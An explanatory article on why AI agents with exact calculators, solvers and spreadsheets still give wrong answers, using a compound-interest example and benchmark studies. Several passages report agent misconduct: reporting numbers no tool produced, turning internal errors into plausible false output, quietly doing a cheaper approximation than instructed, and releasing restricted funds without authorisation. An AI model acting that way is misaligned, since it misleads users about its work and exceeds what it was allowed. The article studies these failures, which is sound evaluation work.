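# Errors That Remain When an AI Agent's Tools Compute Exactly

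## What an exact tool guarantees and what it leaves to the agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, chooses software to run, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it has an answer. For quantitative work, the software may be a calculator, a statistics library, an optimisation solver or a physics simulator. Such software is an exact tool if it returns the correct result, within a tolerance, for the input and method it receives. NASA (2024), in its standard for models and simulations, includes rounding and the truncation of infinite series among the numerical errors that come with computation. A well-tested tool keeps these errors too small to matter.

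Exact tools remove a kind of mistake that language models are prone to make. A language model writes a number the way it writes a word, by predicting what comes next, and the prediction can be wrong. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told GPT-5.2 to multiply two numbers and answer with only the integer. It got every product right when both numbers were 126 or less, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. A pocket calculator does not make this mistake, but an agent with a calculator can still return a wrong number, for example because it misread the request or took a figure from the wrong column. A residual error is a wrong final answer that occurs even though every tool computed correctly.

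### The loop and the tool call

The developer of an agent gives the language model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs (the arguments). Ordinary code then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

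OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates this with a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The language model requests the weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The application runs the tool, which returns 25 degrees Celsius, and the language model turns that into a sentence. The agent read the request, picked the tool, filled in the argument and worded the report, while the tool only looked up the weather.

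Developers can force the arguments to fit the schema, a setting that OpenAI calls strict mode. This constrains their form, but a schema that requires a number for an interest rate accepts both 0.06 and 0.006. Having a tool also doesn't ensure that an agent will use it. Sato notes that an agent may do a small multiplication itself to save a call, or make a mistake when it puts the result into its answer. Some agents also report numbers that no tool produced.

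### One savings question, several wrong answers

We can write the answer as y = f(x), where x is the data, f is the method (an equation, a statistical test, or a physical or predictive model) and y is the result. The tool guarantees only that y is right for the f and x it is given. The agent decides which question y is meant to answer, finds x, picks f, writes both in a form the tool can run (the formulation) and reports what the tool returns.

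Suppose someone invests 10,000 for five years at 6% a year and asks what it will be worth. With annual compounding, the formula is P(1 + r)ⁿ, where P is the amount invested, r the yearly rate and n the number of years, and the answer is 13,382.26. The table shows how an agent can miss the right answer even when the tool makes no mistake.

| What the agent got wrong | What the tool evaluated | What the user reads |
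|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 × 1.06⁵ | 13,382.26 |
| Method: simple interest | 10,000 × (1 + 5 × 0.06) | 13,000.00 |
| Data: a rate of 0.6% in place of 6% | 10,000 × 1.006⁵ | 10,303.62 |
| Formulation: a yearly loop that runs four times | 10,000 × 1.06⁴ | 12,624.77 |
| Question: the user wanted purchasing power under 2% inflation | 10,000 × 1.06⁵ | 13,382.26 (needed: 12,120.72) |
| Report: the balance presented as the interest earned | 10,000 × 1.06⁵ | 13,382.26 (interest: 3,382.26) |

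The purchasing-power case is awkward because checking the calculation line by line would reveal no mistakes. The user needed 13,382.26 divided by 1.02⁵, but the agent correctly answered a different question, down to the last digit.

How much the guarantee covers depends on the tool. A savings calculator has the compound-interest formula built in, so an agent that uses it can get the method wrong only by choosing the wrong calculator. A Python interpreter guarantees much less. It runs whatever program it receives, so the agent is responsible for both the method and the formulation. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) therefore recommends "calibrated reliance", in which a calculator's arithmetic needs a glance, an established library routine needs checks at its interface, and a simulation that an agent has written for the occasion needs the full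 set of checks every time.

### Where the division of labour came from

Language models have used exact tools for only a few years. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a language model learned to put its arithmetic inside special brackets. When it reached the equals sign, a small program evaluated the expression in Python and inserted the result in place of the number the model would have written. The model still did the rest of its reasoning in prose.

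*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) moved the whole solution step from the language model to Python. The model, Codex, read a problem such as "Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3" and wrote a short program, which Python then ran. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 65.6% with written reasoning to 72.0%. On a version with one number in each question replaced by a random integer of up to seven digits, it rose much more, from 23.1% to 61.2%, as one would expect if the tool was fixing arithmetic. Even with Python doing the arithmetic, 28% of the ordinary problems and almost 39% of the large-number ones still came out wrong. Language models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so these percentages are out of date.

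Exact software has long been weaker at finding the relevant equations than at solving them. Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, remark on this weakness in WolframAlpha, a computational engine that accepts questions in plain language. Agents took over the task of finding the equations, but the five language models the team tested, all from 2024 or earlier, often misunderstood the context of a problem and made wrong assumptions.

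*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations in October 2025, including a savings question much like the one above. The chatbots answered 45 to 63% correctly. Rounding and calculation slips, which an exact tool could remove, made up 68% of the errors. Another 30% came from wrong formulas, wrong assumptions and wrong input values, which no calculator would fix. The 68% probably overstates how much of the trouble was serious arithmetic error, because most of the research team works for a company that makes online calculators and the marking was strict enough to fail a body-mass index of 31.8 in place of 31.9.

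### Engineering equations with and without a solver

Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) ran the comparison directly in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, using 100 problems they wrote from seven fields of engineering. Each problem leads to an equation that engineers normally solve by successive approximation. A typical problem is to find a satellite's position in its orbit. Kepler's equation, M = E − e sin E, makes it easy to calculate M from E, but the engineer knows M and needs E, and no simple formula gives E from M.

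Six language models, current in late 2025, attempted every problem in two ways. For direct prediction, they were told to give the numerical answer at once. For solver-assisted work, they wrote the equation in the form f(x) = 0 and proposed a starting guess x₀, and a program then applied the Newton–Raphson method. The method replaces each guess xₙ with xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ), where f′ is the slope of f, until the guesses settle. The score was the average relative error across the problems, where relative error is the distance from the true answer divided by the true answer.

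Direct prediction gave mean relative errors of 0.765 to 1.237, depending on the language model. With the solver, these errors fell to between 0.225 and 0.301, a cut of 67.9 to 81.8%. Assisted answers were still off by about a quarter on average, which Kodathala and Vunnam call unacceptable for most engineering design.

They trace the remaining errors to the equation and the starting guess, which the language model still supplied. Sometimes the model wrote the wrong equation, and the solver found the root of that equation. In other cases the equation was right but the starting guess was poor. The van der Waals equation for real gases, for example, is cubic in the volume and can have several roots, and a guess outside the physically possible range can send the iteration far from the answer. The solver failed to converge in 1 to 2% of cases. On the thermodynamics problems, which used the van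 der Waals equation, the solver did not reduce the mean error, which was 0.389 without it and 0.390 with it.

Most of the headline reduction also comes from one field. In the 16 electronics problems, all about diode circuits, the error fell from 5.098 to 0.353. If each field is weighted by its number of problems, those 16 account for roughly 95% of the improvement, and the error on the other 84 fell only from about 0.28 to about 0.24. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the diode result to the exponential in the diode equation, which magnifies small errors. But the answer is a voltage, which changes only with the logarithm of the current. In their sample circuit it is 0.696 volts, and the textbook rule of thumb, 0.7, is within 1% of that. When direct answers miss by five times the true value, a misread question or a faulty reference answer seems a more likely cause than imprecise arithmetic.

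The direct prompt discouraged any working, which probably made direct prediction look worse than it needed to. The solver also stopped when it came within 0.0001 of the known correct answer, which a real user wouldn't have. This rule could stop the iteration of a wrong equation just as it happened to pass the correct answer. The study is good evidence that a solver leaves formulation errors in place, but its percentages are a poor guide to how much error an engineer would encounter.

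### Loud and silent errors

A loud error stops the run or gives an obviously absurd result, while a silent error gives a plausible result without any warning. The savings question can produce both. An agent that writes "1.06 ^ 5" in Python gets an error message, because the caret is not Python's power operator. An agent that enters the rate as 6 instead of 0.06 gets 168,070,000, which is clearly absurd. Entering 0.6% gives 10,303.62, a low but plausible return. The last two mistakes both misplace the decimal point and differ only in size. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, describe the same range from loud to silent errors for the time step of a simulation.

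*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* recommends predicting the result's sign, units and order of magnitude before running anything. Such a prediction would immediately show that the 168 million is wrong, but it wouldn't help with 13,000 or 12,624.77.

When a tool returns an error message, the agent reads it, changes the input and tries again. This loop tends to filter out errors that produce a message, so the errors that reach the user are disproportionately silent. Fixing a reported error can also introduce a silent one. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) identifies recurring failures in agent-written simulation inputs, including corrections that break a part of the input that already worked and faulty setups that nobody detects because the simulation runs to completion.

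An agent's output can also hide an explicit error from the user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 incidents from eight weeks of one continuously running agent system. It uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases where the system turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fits the context but is false. A conventional program that loses its data source crashes or returns nothing, whereas a language model with an error message in its context may write a fluent paragraph instead.

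### Verification and validation

Engineers who rely on simulation have long distinguished verification from validation. Roache (1998), following earlier authors, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Software engineers make the same distinction. In *The difference between verification and validation*, Easterbrook (2010) explains that verification checks whether a system is well engineered and free of errors, while validation checks whether it meets the customer's actual needs.

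Verification requires a specification, which is a precise statement of the problem to be solved. If the specification for the savings question is "annual compounding, five years, 6%", the loop that runs four times fails verification, and a second program could catch the error. If the agent wrote "simple interest" into the specification, an answer of 13,000 passes. The purchasing-power case also passes, however often the check is repeated, because detecting that error requires knowing the user's purpose, which is not part of the calculation.

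Neither check clearly covers the 0.6% rate, because the equation is right and the program solves it, but the input is false. NASA covers this separately with the input pedigree, a record that traces each input from its source through every step of storage and processing. With such a record, someone can trace the rate back to the bank's own document and see that it is 6%.

Validating a physical simulation means comparing it with measurements. A simulation can be "numerically perfect but empirically inadequate" (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026) when its model omits an important process or is applied outside the conditions it suits. Modellers often adjust uncertain parameters until a simulation matches known data. Agreement with those same data then proves little, so validation requires measurements that were not used in the adjustment.

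NASA's definition of validation also requires accuracy to be judged "from the perspective of the intended uses", so the same output can be valid for one person and invalid for another. This matters a good deal for agents because two savers may well type the same sentence and need different answers. One who wants to know what the bank statement will show in five years should get 13,382.26, while one who wants to know what the money will buy should get 12,120.72.

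## How the remaining failures divide among their causes

Most of the chatbots' errors in *The ORCA Benchmark* were slips in rounding or calculation. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Benchek, Bennett and colleagues classified the causes of 74 low-scoring runs by agents that could execute code and use accounting software, and attributed none to faulty calculation. Studies differ on how failures divide among the other causes, partly because they define those causes differently.

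### Spreadsheets built from scratch

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks written by finance experts. In each task, an agent builds a complete financial model, such as a company valuation or a loan schedule, in a workbook. The spreadsheet program is the exact tool because it does the arithmetic, while the agent chooses the formulas. The agent receives instructions, input figures and a list of questions, and the correct answers come from the experts' own solution. The experts estimate that the longest task would take 33 hours for someone with at least three years' experience.

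The team tested 20 agents, made by combining eight language models with up to four harnesses (the software around a model, including its tools and default settings). A program compared each agent's answers with the reference solution, and one wrong or missing answer failed the whole attempt. A correct number typed in without a formula also failed the attempt, because nobody can check where it came from. One task has 130 questions, so an agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right would pass it only 27% of the time. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the best agent answered every question correctly in 59% of cases.

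Poeltl and colleagues then looked at every attempt that failed on its answers and found five main causes.

| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while a committed credit line stood unused |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
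| Implementation errors | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The 44% is striking because the experts had repeatedly revised the instructions to remove ambiguities. On the task with 130 questions, seven agents reported the balance of share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for its cash-flow movement, 26.4 million. The 28% is harder to interpret because the reference solutions follow prevailing industry practice where finance has no uniform convention, so some of these failures may be defensible choices that differ from the task author's.

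The 2% for missing sense checks probably understates how much checking matters. A missing check only lets an existing error through, so most failures that a check could have caught will appear under the mistake that caused them. Most agents did include sense checks, but these almost always compared parts of the workbook with each other.

### What the shares say about stronger agents

The 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, which Poeltl and colleagues call frontier agents, fail for the same reasons as the eight built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen, but in different proportions. Misreading and poor judgment account for 85% of the frontier agents' failed attempts and 52% of the others'. Errors in building or delivering the workbook account for 13% of the frontier agents' failed attempts and 47% of the others'.

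These percentages are shares of failures, and the frontier agents failed on fewer tasks. If frontier agents fail a fraction F of their attempts and the others fail a fraction N, building and delivery errors spoil 0.13F of the frontier agents' attempts and 0.47N of the others'. Since F is smaller than N, the frontier agents' rate is less than 28% of the others'. Misreading and judgment errors spoil 0.85F and 0.52N, so the frontier agents have a lower rate of these errors only if F is below about 0.61N.

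The pooled figures allow a rough estimate of F. Misreading and judgment together cause 72% of all failed attempts. If w is the frontier agents' share of failed attempts, then 0.85w + 0.52(1 − w) = 0.72, which gives w ≈ 0.61. If every agent tried every task, frontier agents also made 60% of all attempts, so F and N must be close. Allowing for rounding in the published percentages, F could be at most about a tenth lower than N. On this estimate, frontier agents failed through misreading or poor judgment roughly one and a half times as often as the others did.

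Misreadings probably make up a larger share of better language models' failures because those models have fewer breakdowns that hide misreadings, not because they read instructions worse. Suppose two agents each misread 30 tasks in 100. The first builds every workbook properly, so it fails 30 times, always through misreading. The second also leaves 40 workbooks unusable, regardless of whether it understood the task, and whoever sorts the failures classifies those 40 as delivery failures. They include 12 of its 30 misreadings, so it fails 58 times, and only 18 of those failures, or 31%, count as misreadings.

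The MBABench-2.0 figures are therefore good evidence that stronger agents make far fewer building and delivery errors, but weak evidence about whether they misread less. Even the difference in building errors may be partly due to the harness, because the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models ran in Codex, a coding tool that OpenAI built and has probably tuned for its own models.

### Accounting tasks with files to search

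Agents in APEX-Accounting have to look for their figures, unlike agents in MBABench-2.0, which get theirs in labelled tables. Benchek and colleagues wrote APEX-Accounting's 160 bookkeeping tasks, which are set in ten invented companies. A task needs 7.5 files on average, most of them among the company's spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting records, and the designers planted contradictions in those records. The 74 runs came from the three best agents, built on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1. A language model sorted the runs into categories that accounting experts helped to define.

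Reasoning failures accounted for 53 of the 74 runs, or 72%. Another ten were failures to gather information, eight were failures to follow or understand instructions, and three were failures of planning. None were classified as tool-use failures. The largest group within reasoning was faulty inference from non-numerical information, with 22 runs. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released 15,000 dollars of restricted funds. In another 16 runs, the agent used the wrong method to filter, join or add up records.

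Instruction errors make up 11% of failures in APEX-Accounting, against 44% in MBABench-2.0. Both the tasks and the labels differ. An APEX-Accounting prompt is short, while an MBABench-2.0 workbook can contain several hundred assumptions. When an agent used simple interest although the instructions called for the Canadian compound method, Poeltl and colleagues counted the mistake as a misreading. In APEX-Accounting, it could count as a reasoning failure, because one of the reasoning categories covers agents that apply a default approach and overlook a documented exception. In the savings example, using simple interest was an error of method.

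A benchmark's design also determines which causes of failure can appear in its results. MBABench-2.0 has no category for faulty data, and its designers generated nearly all the supporting data themselves. Benchek and colleagues have a category for agents that should have asked for clarification, but no run fell into it. They had removed 24 candidate tasks with incomplete information, in which the right response was to ask or to decline. Both sets of shares are therefore weak evidence of how often messy data or vague requests cause failures, and an agent in ordinary use is likely to meet both.

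### Bug reports and workflow stages

Failures during tool use are a much larger share of those in bug reports than of those in research papers. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts failures by stage of the agent's work, using 397 records from papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The execution stage, in which the agent calls tools and reacts to their results, held 77.3% of the GitHub records but only 30.7% of those from papers. Understanding the goal and writing the final answer together held about 11% of the GitHub records and 14% of those from papers.

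The GitHub figures come from bug reports, which favour errors that people notice, and misreadings usually go unnoticed. Their small share of the reports therefore doesn't show that misreading is a minor problem. Li and colleagues warn that they cannot tell from their data whether a failure is absent or only unreported, and that the shares are not estimates of how common each failure is.

In 47.5% of the GitHub records, the main responsibility lay outside the agent, so many of them are not residual errors. Failures of external tools and services alone made up 26.3% of the records. The GitHub searches also ended in 2025, so the records describe older agents than the two finance benchmarks do.

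*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by the kind of work the agent was doing. It tested 12 agents on 344 data-science tasks, using three language models that newer ones have since overtaken. Seven of its ten categories are skills, such as preprocessing, analysis and modelling. The other three are exceeding an overall limit on time or steps, running out of time on a single step, and failing to repair an error the software had reported. Analysis was the largest category. The skill categories show a developer where the work went wrong, but they don't identify the cause. A wrong average filed under analysis, for example, could come from a misread request, an unsuitable statistic or a slip in the code.

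The table matches the categories of the four studies with the five places where an error can enter. The matches are approximate.

| Where the error enters | Poeltl and colleagues | Benchek and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Misreading of instructions | Instruction following | Goal interpretation | No category |
| Data | No category | Information gathering | No separate stage | Format handling, preprocessing |
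| Method | Lack of professional judgment | Most reasoning failures | Planning | Analysis and modelling, in part |
| Formulation | Implementation errors, broken formulas | Data handling, in part | Execution | Any skill, in part |
| Report | Blank answer cells | Final output mistakes (none found) | Final response | Visualisation, in part |
| No clear match | Missing sense checks | Planning and reflection | Inherited limits of the language model, external tool failures | Time and step limits, failed repairs |

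Other classifications divide the failures along different lines. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) grouped more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, including planning, coordination between agents and safety. They acknowledge that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

### One failure with several causes

The causes' shares of the failures add up to 100% only if each failure is assigned one cause, but many failures have more than one. Suppose the agent with the savings question enters a rate of 0.6% instead of 6% and writes a loop that runs four times instead of five. It returns 10,242.17. Correcting only the rate gives 12,624.77, and correcting only the loop gives 10,303.62. The right answer, 13,382.26, requires both corrections. Under a rule that picks the earliest mistake, this is a data error, but someone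 who found the faulty loop first might call it a formulation error.

Li and colleagues assign a failure to the stage where the defect entered if there is evidence of that, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible. This fallback probably increases the number of failures assigned to the execution stage, because a misunderstanding often leaves no trace until the agent acts on it. Two annotators who independently assigned stages using written rules did not fully agree. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.69 on a sample of the GitHub records and 0.61 on a sample from the papers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

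A single label can leave out much of why a run failed. Benchek and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to check how a law firm had recorded the costs it advanced for its clients. The agent found a balance of zero in both sets of records, reported that they matched, and missed 23,500 dollars of contract attorneys' fees that the firm had wrongly booked as an expense. It had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the cost. Benchek and colleagues classify the primary failure as incomplete information gathering. They also note a secondary reasoning failure, since the agent took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting, when the balance was zero because the fees were missing from it.

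A more direct way to test a supposed cause is to remove it and rerun the task. Sun and colleagues had attributed some failures to time and step limits, so they raised the limits and reran a sample of up to ten tasks. Scores did not improve significantly. With higher overall limits, the agents stayed longer in unproductive loops, and with more time per step, some followed worse lines of reasoning. The limits had determined when these runs stopped, but the agents were not on their way to a correct answer.

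## Misreading what the user asked

An agent can misread a request in at least three ways. Suppose the bank in the savings question compounds monthly. If the user writes "compounded monthly" and the agent compounds once a year, it has overlooked an instruction and returns 13,382.26 instead of 13,488.50. If the user doesn't mention inflation and the agent reports the bank balance without saying that it ignored rising prices, it has made a silent reading. It chose one of several possible interpretations by default and didn't say which. If the user asks for the effective annual rate, the bank's record contains only "rate: 6%", and the agent reports 6% as the effective rate, it has mislabeled the figure. The 6% is the nominal rate, and with monthly compounding the effective rate is 6.17%.

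Misreadings caused 44% of the failed spreadsheet attempts in the study by Poeltl and colleagues. Most were probably overlooked instructions, since the tasks were meant to be fully specified.

### Instructions that the agent overlooks

An agent can get the right result and still break an instruction about how to get it. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) measured this separately from failure at the task itself. The benchmark simulates 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, and gives agents errands such as answering a husband's email to move a family dinner. Some errands come with extra instructions, such as texting him afterwards or using a set format for the final report. Twelve language models attempted these tasks in five harnesses. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent left every service in the right state and reported correctly to the user, but broke an instruction.

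The annotators had added instructions to each of these tasks until a reference model failed, so the 30.6% doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, a check of the outcome alone can miss the mistake, even with current models. Agents most often broke instructions about the content and format of a response, whether to ask or proceed, and the procedure to follow. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rate for instructions about when to ask, at 1.1%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was best at doing things in the required order.

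Instructions are easier to forget in long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, describes agents that drop required file formats or naming rules. Such an agent has to keep track of these constraints for hundreds of steps, often only in compressed notes of its own reasoning. Forgetting may not be the only reason agents drop instructions. In one task from Poeltl and colleagues, an agent built on Kimi K3 had to model a company day by day for ten years. It built a monthly approximation instead, which was far less work.

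Users also complain about ignored instructions. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents that handled a task badly. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of these, and work outside the task another 7.5%. Failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31.43% of the reports to 20.65% between January 2025 and June 2026. Agents may well have improved, but because these are shares of complaints, the fall may partly reflect a rise in complaints about agents that run on without progress. The team also surveyed 73 experienced users and found that how often a type of failure came up on Reddit did not predict how many of them had encountered it.

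Spelling out every requirement may not prevent misreadings, because a longer list gives the agent more to overlook. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 prompts with between one and 19 requirements, and performance fell by as much as 19% as the list grew. Leaving a requirement out was often harmless. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best on format and much worse on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as a weather warning in travel advice. When a developer updated the model, however, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. These models are old now, and newer ones probably cope better with long lists, but a user who leaves a requirement unstated still relies on default behavior that the developer can change.

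### One fund, several correct returns

Every Indian mutual fund comes in two plans, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. Over the three years to 30 September 2026, the Direct plan of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of one million. Someone who asks for "the returns" of the fund hasn't said which plan they hold. The answer also depends on the period and on whether the money was invested all at once or in instalments. Over five years, the Direct plan returned 15.67% a year on a single investment and 13.66% on monthly instalments of 5,000 rupees.

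The example comes from *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "frame collapse" to describe a model that adopts one interpretation of an underspecified question without establishing or stating it. The team counts an ambiguity only if resolving it differently would change the answer by more than a set tolerance. Indian funds suit these tests because their plans are formally defined, their prices are public and the tax rules are precise, so the team could compute the correct answer for every interpretation. The three studies cover ambiguous data, product variants and facts about the investor.

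### A figure under the wrong label

For the study of ambiguous data, the team wrote 22 questions, each in one precise and two vague wordings, and put them to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B. In one condition, a simulated lookup tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label. In another, it returned a single record whose field name didn't make clear what the figure measured. For 14 of the questions, that figure was not the quantity the user had asked for. On those questions, the models gave 7 wrong answers out of 126 with the labelled data and 96 out of 126 with the single record.

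One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. GPT-4.1 answered with about 850 billion rupees, a figure from the record's "growth" field. That field held the month's change in the funds' total assets, which also includes movements in share prices. The net inflow was about 293 billion rupees.

Mislabeling a figure can also reverse a conclusion. Another question was whether funds that invest in large companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of fifty large Indian companies. The funds had returned 8.2%. The record gave 7.6% for the index, but that figure excluded dividends. With dividends, the index had returned 8.9%. All nine answers stated that the funds had beaten the index, and three of them called the 7.6% the total return.

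Precise wording was not enough to prevent this. On precisely worded questions, the models put the user's label on the wrong figure in 26 of 42 answers from a single record, but in none of 42 answers from labelled data. The error is partly understandable, because when a tool answers a question about net inflow with one number, that number appears to be the net inflow. The prompt also told the models to use any data provided, but removing that line did not make mislabels rarer. Rewriting the questions to name the field they needed made no difference either.

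Clearer field names helped in some cases. The team kept the single record but renamed its fields to state what they measured, then tested three small models. Mislabels fell from 42 to 10 of 54 where the renamed record plainly concerned a different company, fund, plan or method, but only from 59 to 57 of 72 where the figure was closely related to the one requested. Even after "growth" was renamed to show that it was a change in assets, it was mislabeled as the net inflow in all nine answers to the net-inflow question. This breakdown is exploratory, and the overall effect of renaming was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. If the pattern holds up, developers cannot rely on clear field names to prevent the easiest confusions, those between closely related figures.

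Some newer models still have the problem. Yadav and colleagues repeated the test on five more models, and GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in only 38 of 126 answers because it usually pointed out the gap or asked about it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also recent, was wrong in 99. These counts are probably somewhat high, because some answers were marked wrong for not mentioning the alternative even though they correctly named what the figure measured.

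The three original models asked the user a question in only one of the 162 answers they gave from a single record. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but answer it directly when a user poses it. The models asked clarifying questions even less often when given retrieved documents. Having a figure available seems to make an agent less likely to ask whether it is the right one.

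### When the data offer several readings

In the study of product variants, eleven current models received real price records for ten funds, with both plans clearly labelled. Some questions didn't specify the plan. In others, the user had been "investing" since 2021 but didn't say whether that meant one payment or many. The models could generally answer when the question included these details. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got every such item right, and most of the others got 75 to 99% right. In *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, agents likewise answered 93 to 95% correctly when told the intended meaning, but at most 28.9% when they had to find it out from the user.

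Two language models read the answers, and the team kept those on which both agreed. Of the 713 kept answers to open questions, 149 did not mention the open point. Five of the eleven models tested produced 140 of these, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol produced none. All 81 answers that did not mention the pattern of payments assumed a single lump sum, although a person who has "been investing" for five years may well have paid in more than once.

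Most models listed both plans, but the order of the columns in the data largely determined which came first. In 130 of the 145 answers that showed both, the plan in the first column came first. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs. This is a milder fault than choosing one reading without telling the user, because the user can see both figures. The team didn't test whether people act on the first one. Grok 4.7 also called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in eight of the ten answers that listed it first, and in none that listed it second.

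### Facts about the investor

The right answer to some questions depends on who is asking. In one case from the third study, an investor living outside India asked how much money would arrive after selling a bond fund. The holding was worth 552,835 rupees, of which 52,835 was gain. For a non-resident, India withholds 30% of the gain plus a levy of 4% on that tax, or 52,835 × 0.30 × 1.04 ≈ 16,484 rupees. The investor therefore receives about 536,350 rupees. An agent that assumes the investor is a resident reports the full 552,835.

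The agent had a tool for looking up the investor's profile. The team used two cases and tested mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, which it chose because they had failed in exploratory runs. When a tool description only mentioned the decisive fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked it up in 1 of 10 runs. When a tool or a one-line checklist required the fact, the model looked it up in all 10. It also answered correctly every time when the requirement named that fact.

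Models sometimes looked up a fact and then failed to use it. In another set of 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro found every time that the investor was a non-resident, but in 14 runs it repeated a figure from a calculation tool that had no input for residency. The tool had correctly computed the payout for a resident. GPT-4.1 fetched the required facts in all 10 of its runs but got no answer right. In the non-resident case, it could state the 30% rate when asked, but it applied the rate only if the question explicitly asked for the amount after tax. In the other case, which depended on gains the investor had already made that year, it used a tax rule that India replaced in July 2024, after the model's training data ended. Putting the current rule in the prompt corrected all five runs.

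Making a field required does not provide its value if nobody has recorded it. When the team deleted residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that residency was missing.

Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did much better. They fetched the facts without being required to and were right in all 20 runs. With so few runs, the result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 16% on these two cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also the model that often accepted a wrongly labelled figure, so an agent that looks up missing facts can still fail to check what its data mean.

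Agents still guess at facts that only the user knows. For *MultiVerse*, Yang and colleagues wrote tasks that require a detail missing from every connected service, and they told agents in the prompt to ask for such details. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without consulting the user, and only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded. In many of them, the agent ignored the instruction to ask and used a default instead of the user's answer.

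### Why a check against the data passes these answers

A common automatic check compares an answer with the data behind it. This works well against invented numbers, but it can miss a mislabelled figure or the wrong plan's return, because both are in the data. In exploratory runs, Yadav and colleagues checked whether every percentage in an answer appeared in the tool's output. Of 35 misleading answers about monthly investments, 31 passed.

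They then used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the 162 single-record answers from the first study, which included 44 mislabels, 52 silent readings and 61 acceptable answers. They varied whether the judge was given the user's intended meaning, whether it was given the data, and whether it was given a data dictionary, which is a neutral note on what each field measures.

| Judge knew the intended meaning | What the judge saw besides the answer | Mislabels it identified (of 44) | Wrong answers it passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers it rejected (of 61) |
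|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Question | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Question and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Question and data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Showing the judge the data without the dictionary raised the number of wrong answers it passed from 18 to 43, perhaps because it found the figure in the record and accepted the label, as the answering models had done. Adding the dictionary fixed most of this problem, and it worked even when the judge was not told what the user meant.

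The last row is the realistic one, because a judge in ordinary use would not be given the intended meaning. In that row, the judge rated every mislabel wrong but passed 42 of the 52 silent readings. Passing them was correct under its instructions, which were to decide whether an answer addressed the question as asked, because a silent reading of a vague question does address it. Catching these answers would require either a rule that every answer state its interpretation or a reference solution for each reading, and the team tested neither. The judge also rejected 17 of the 61 acceptable answers, which would be a nuisance in a product that blocked every rejected answer.

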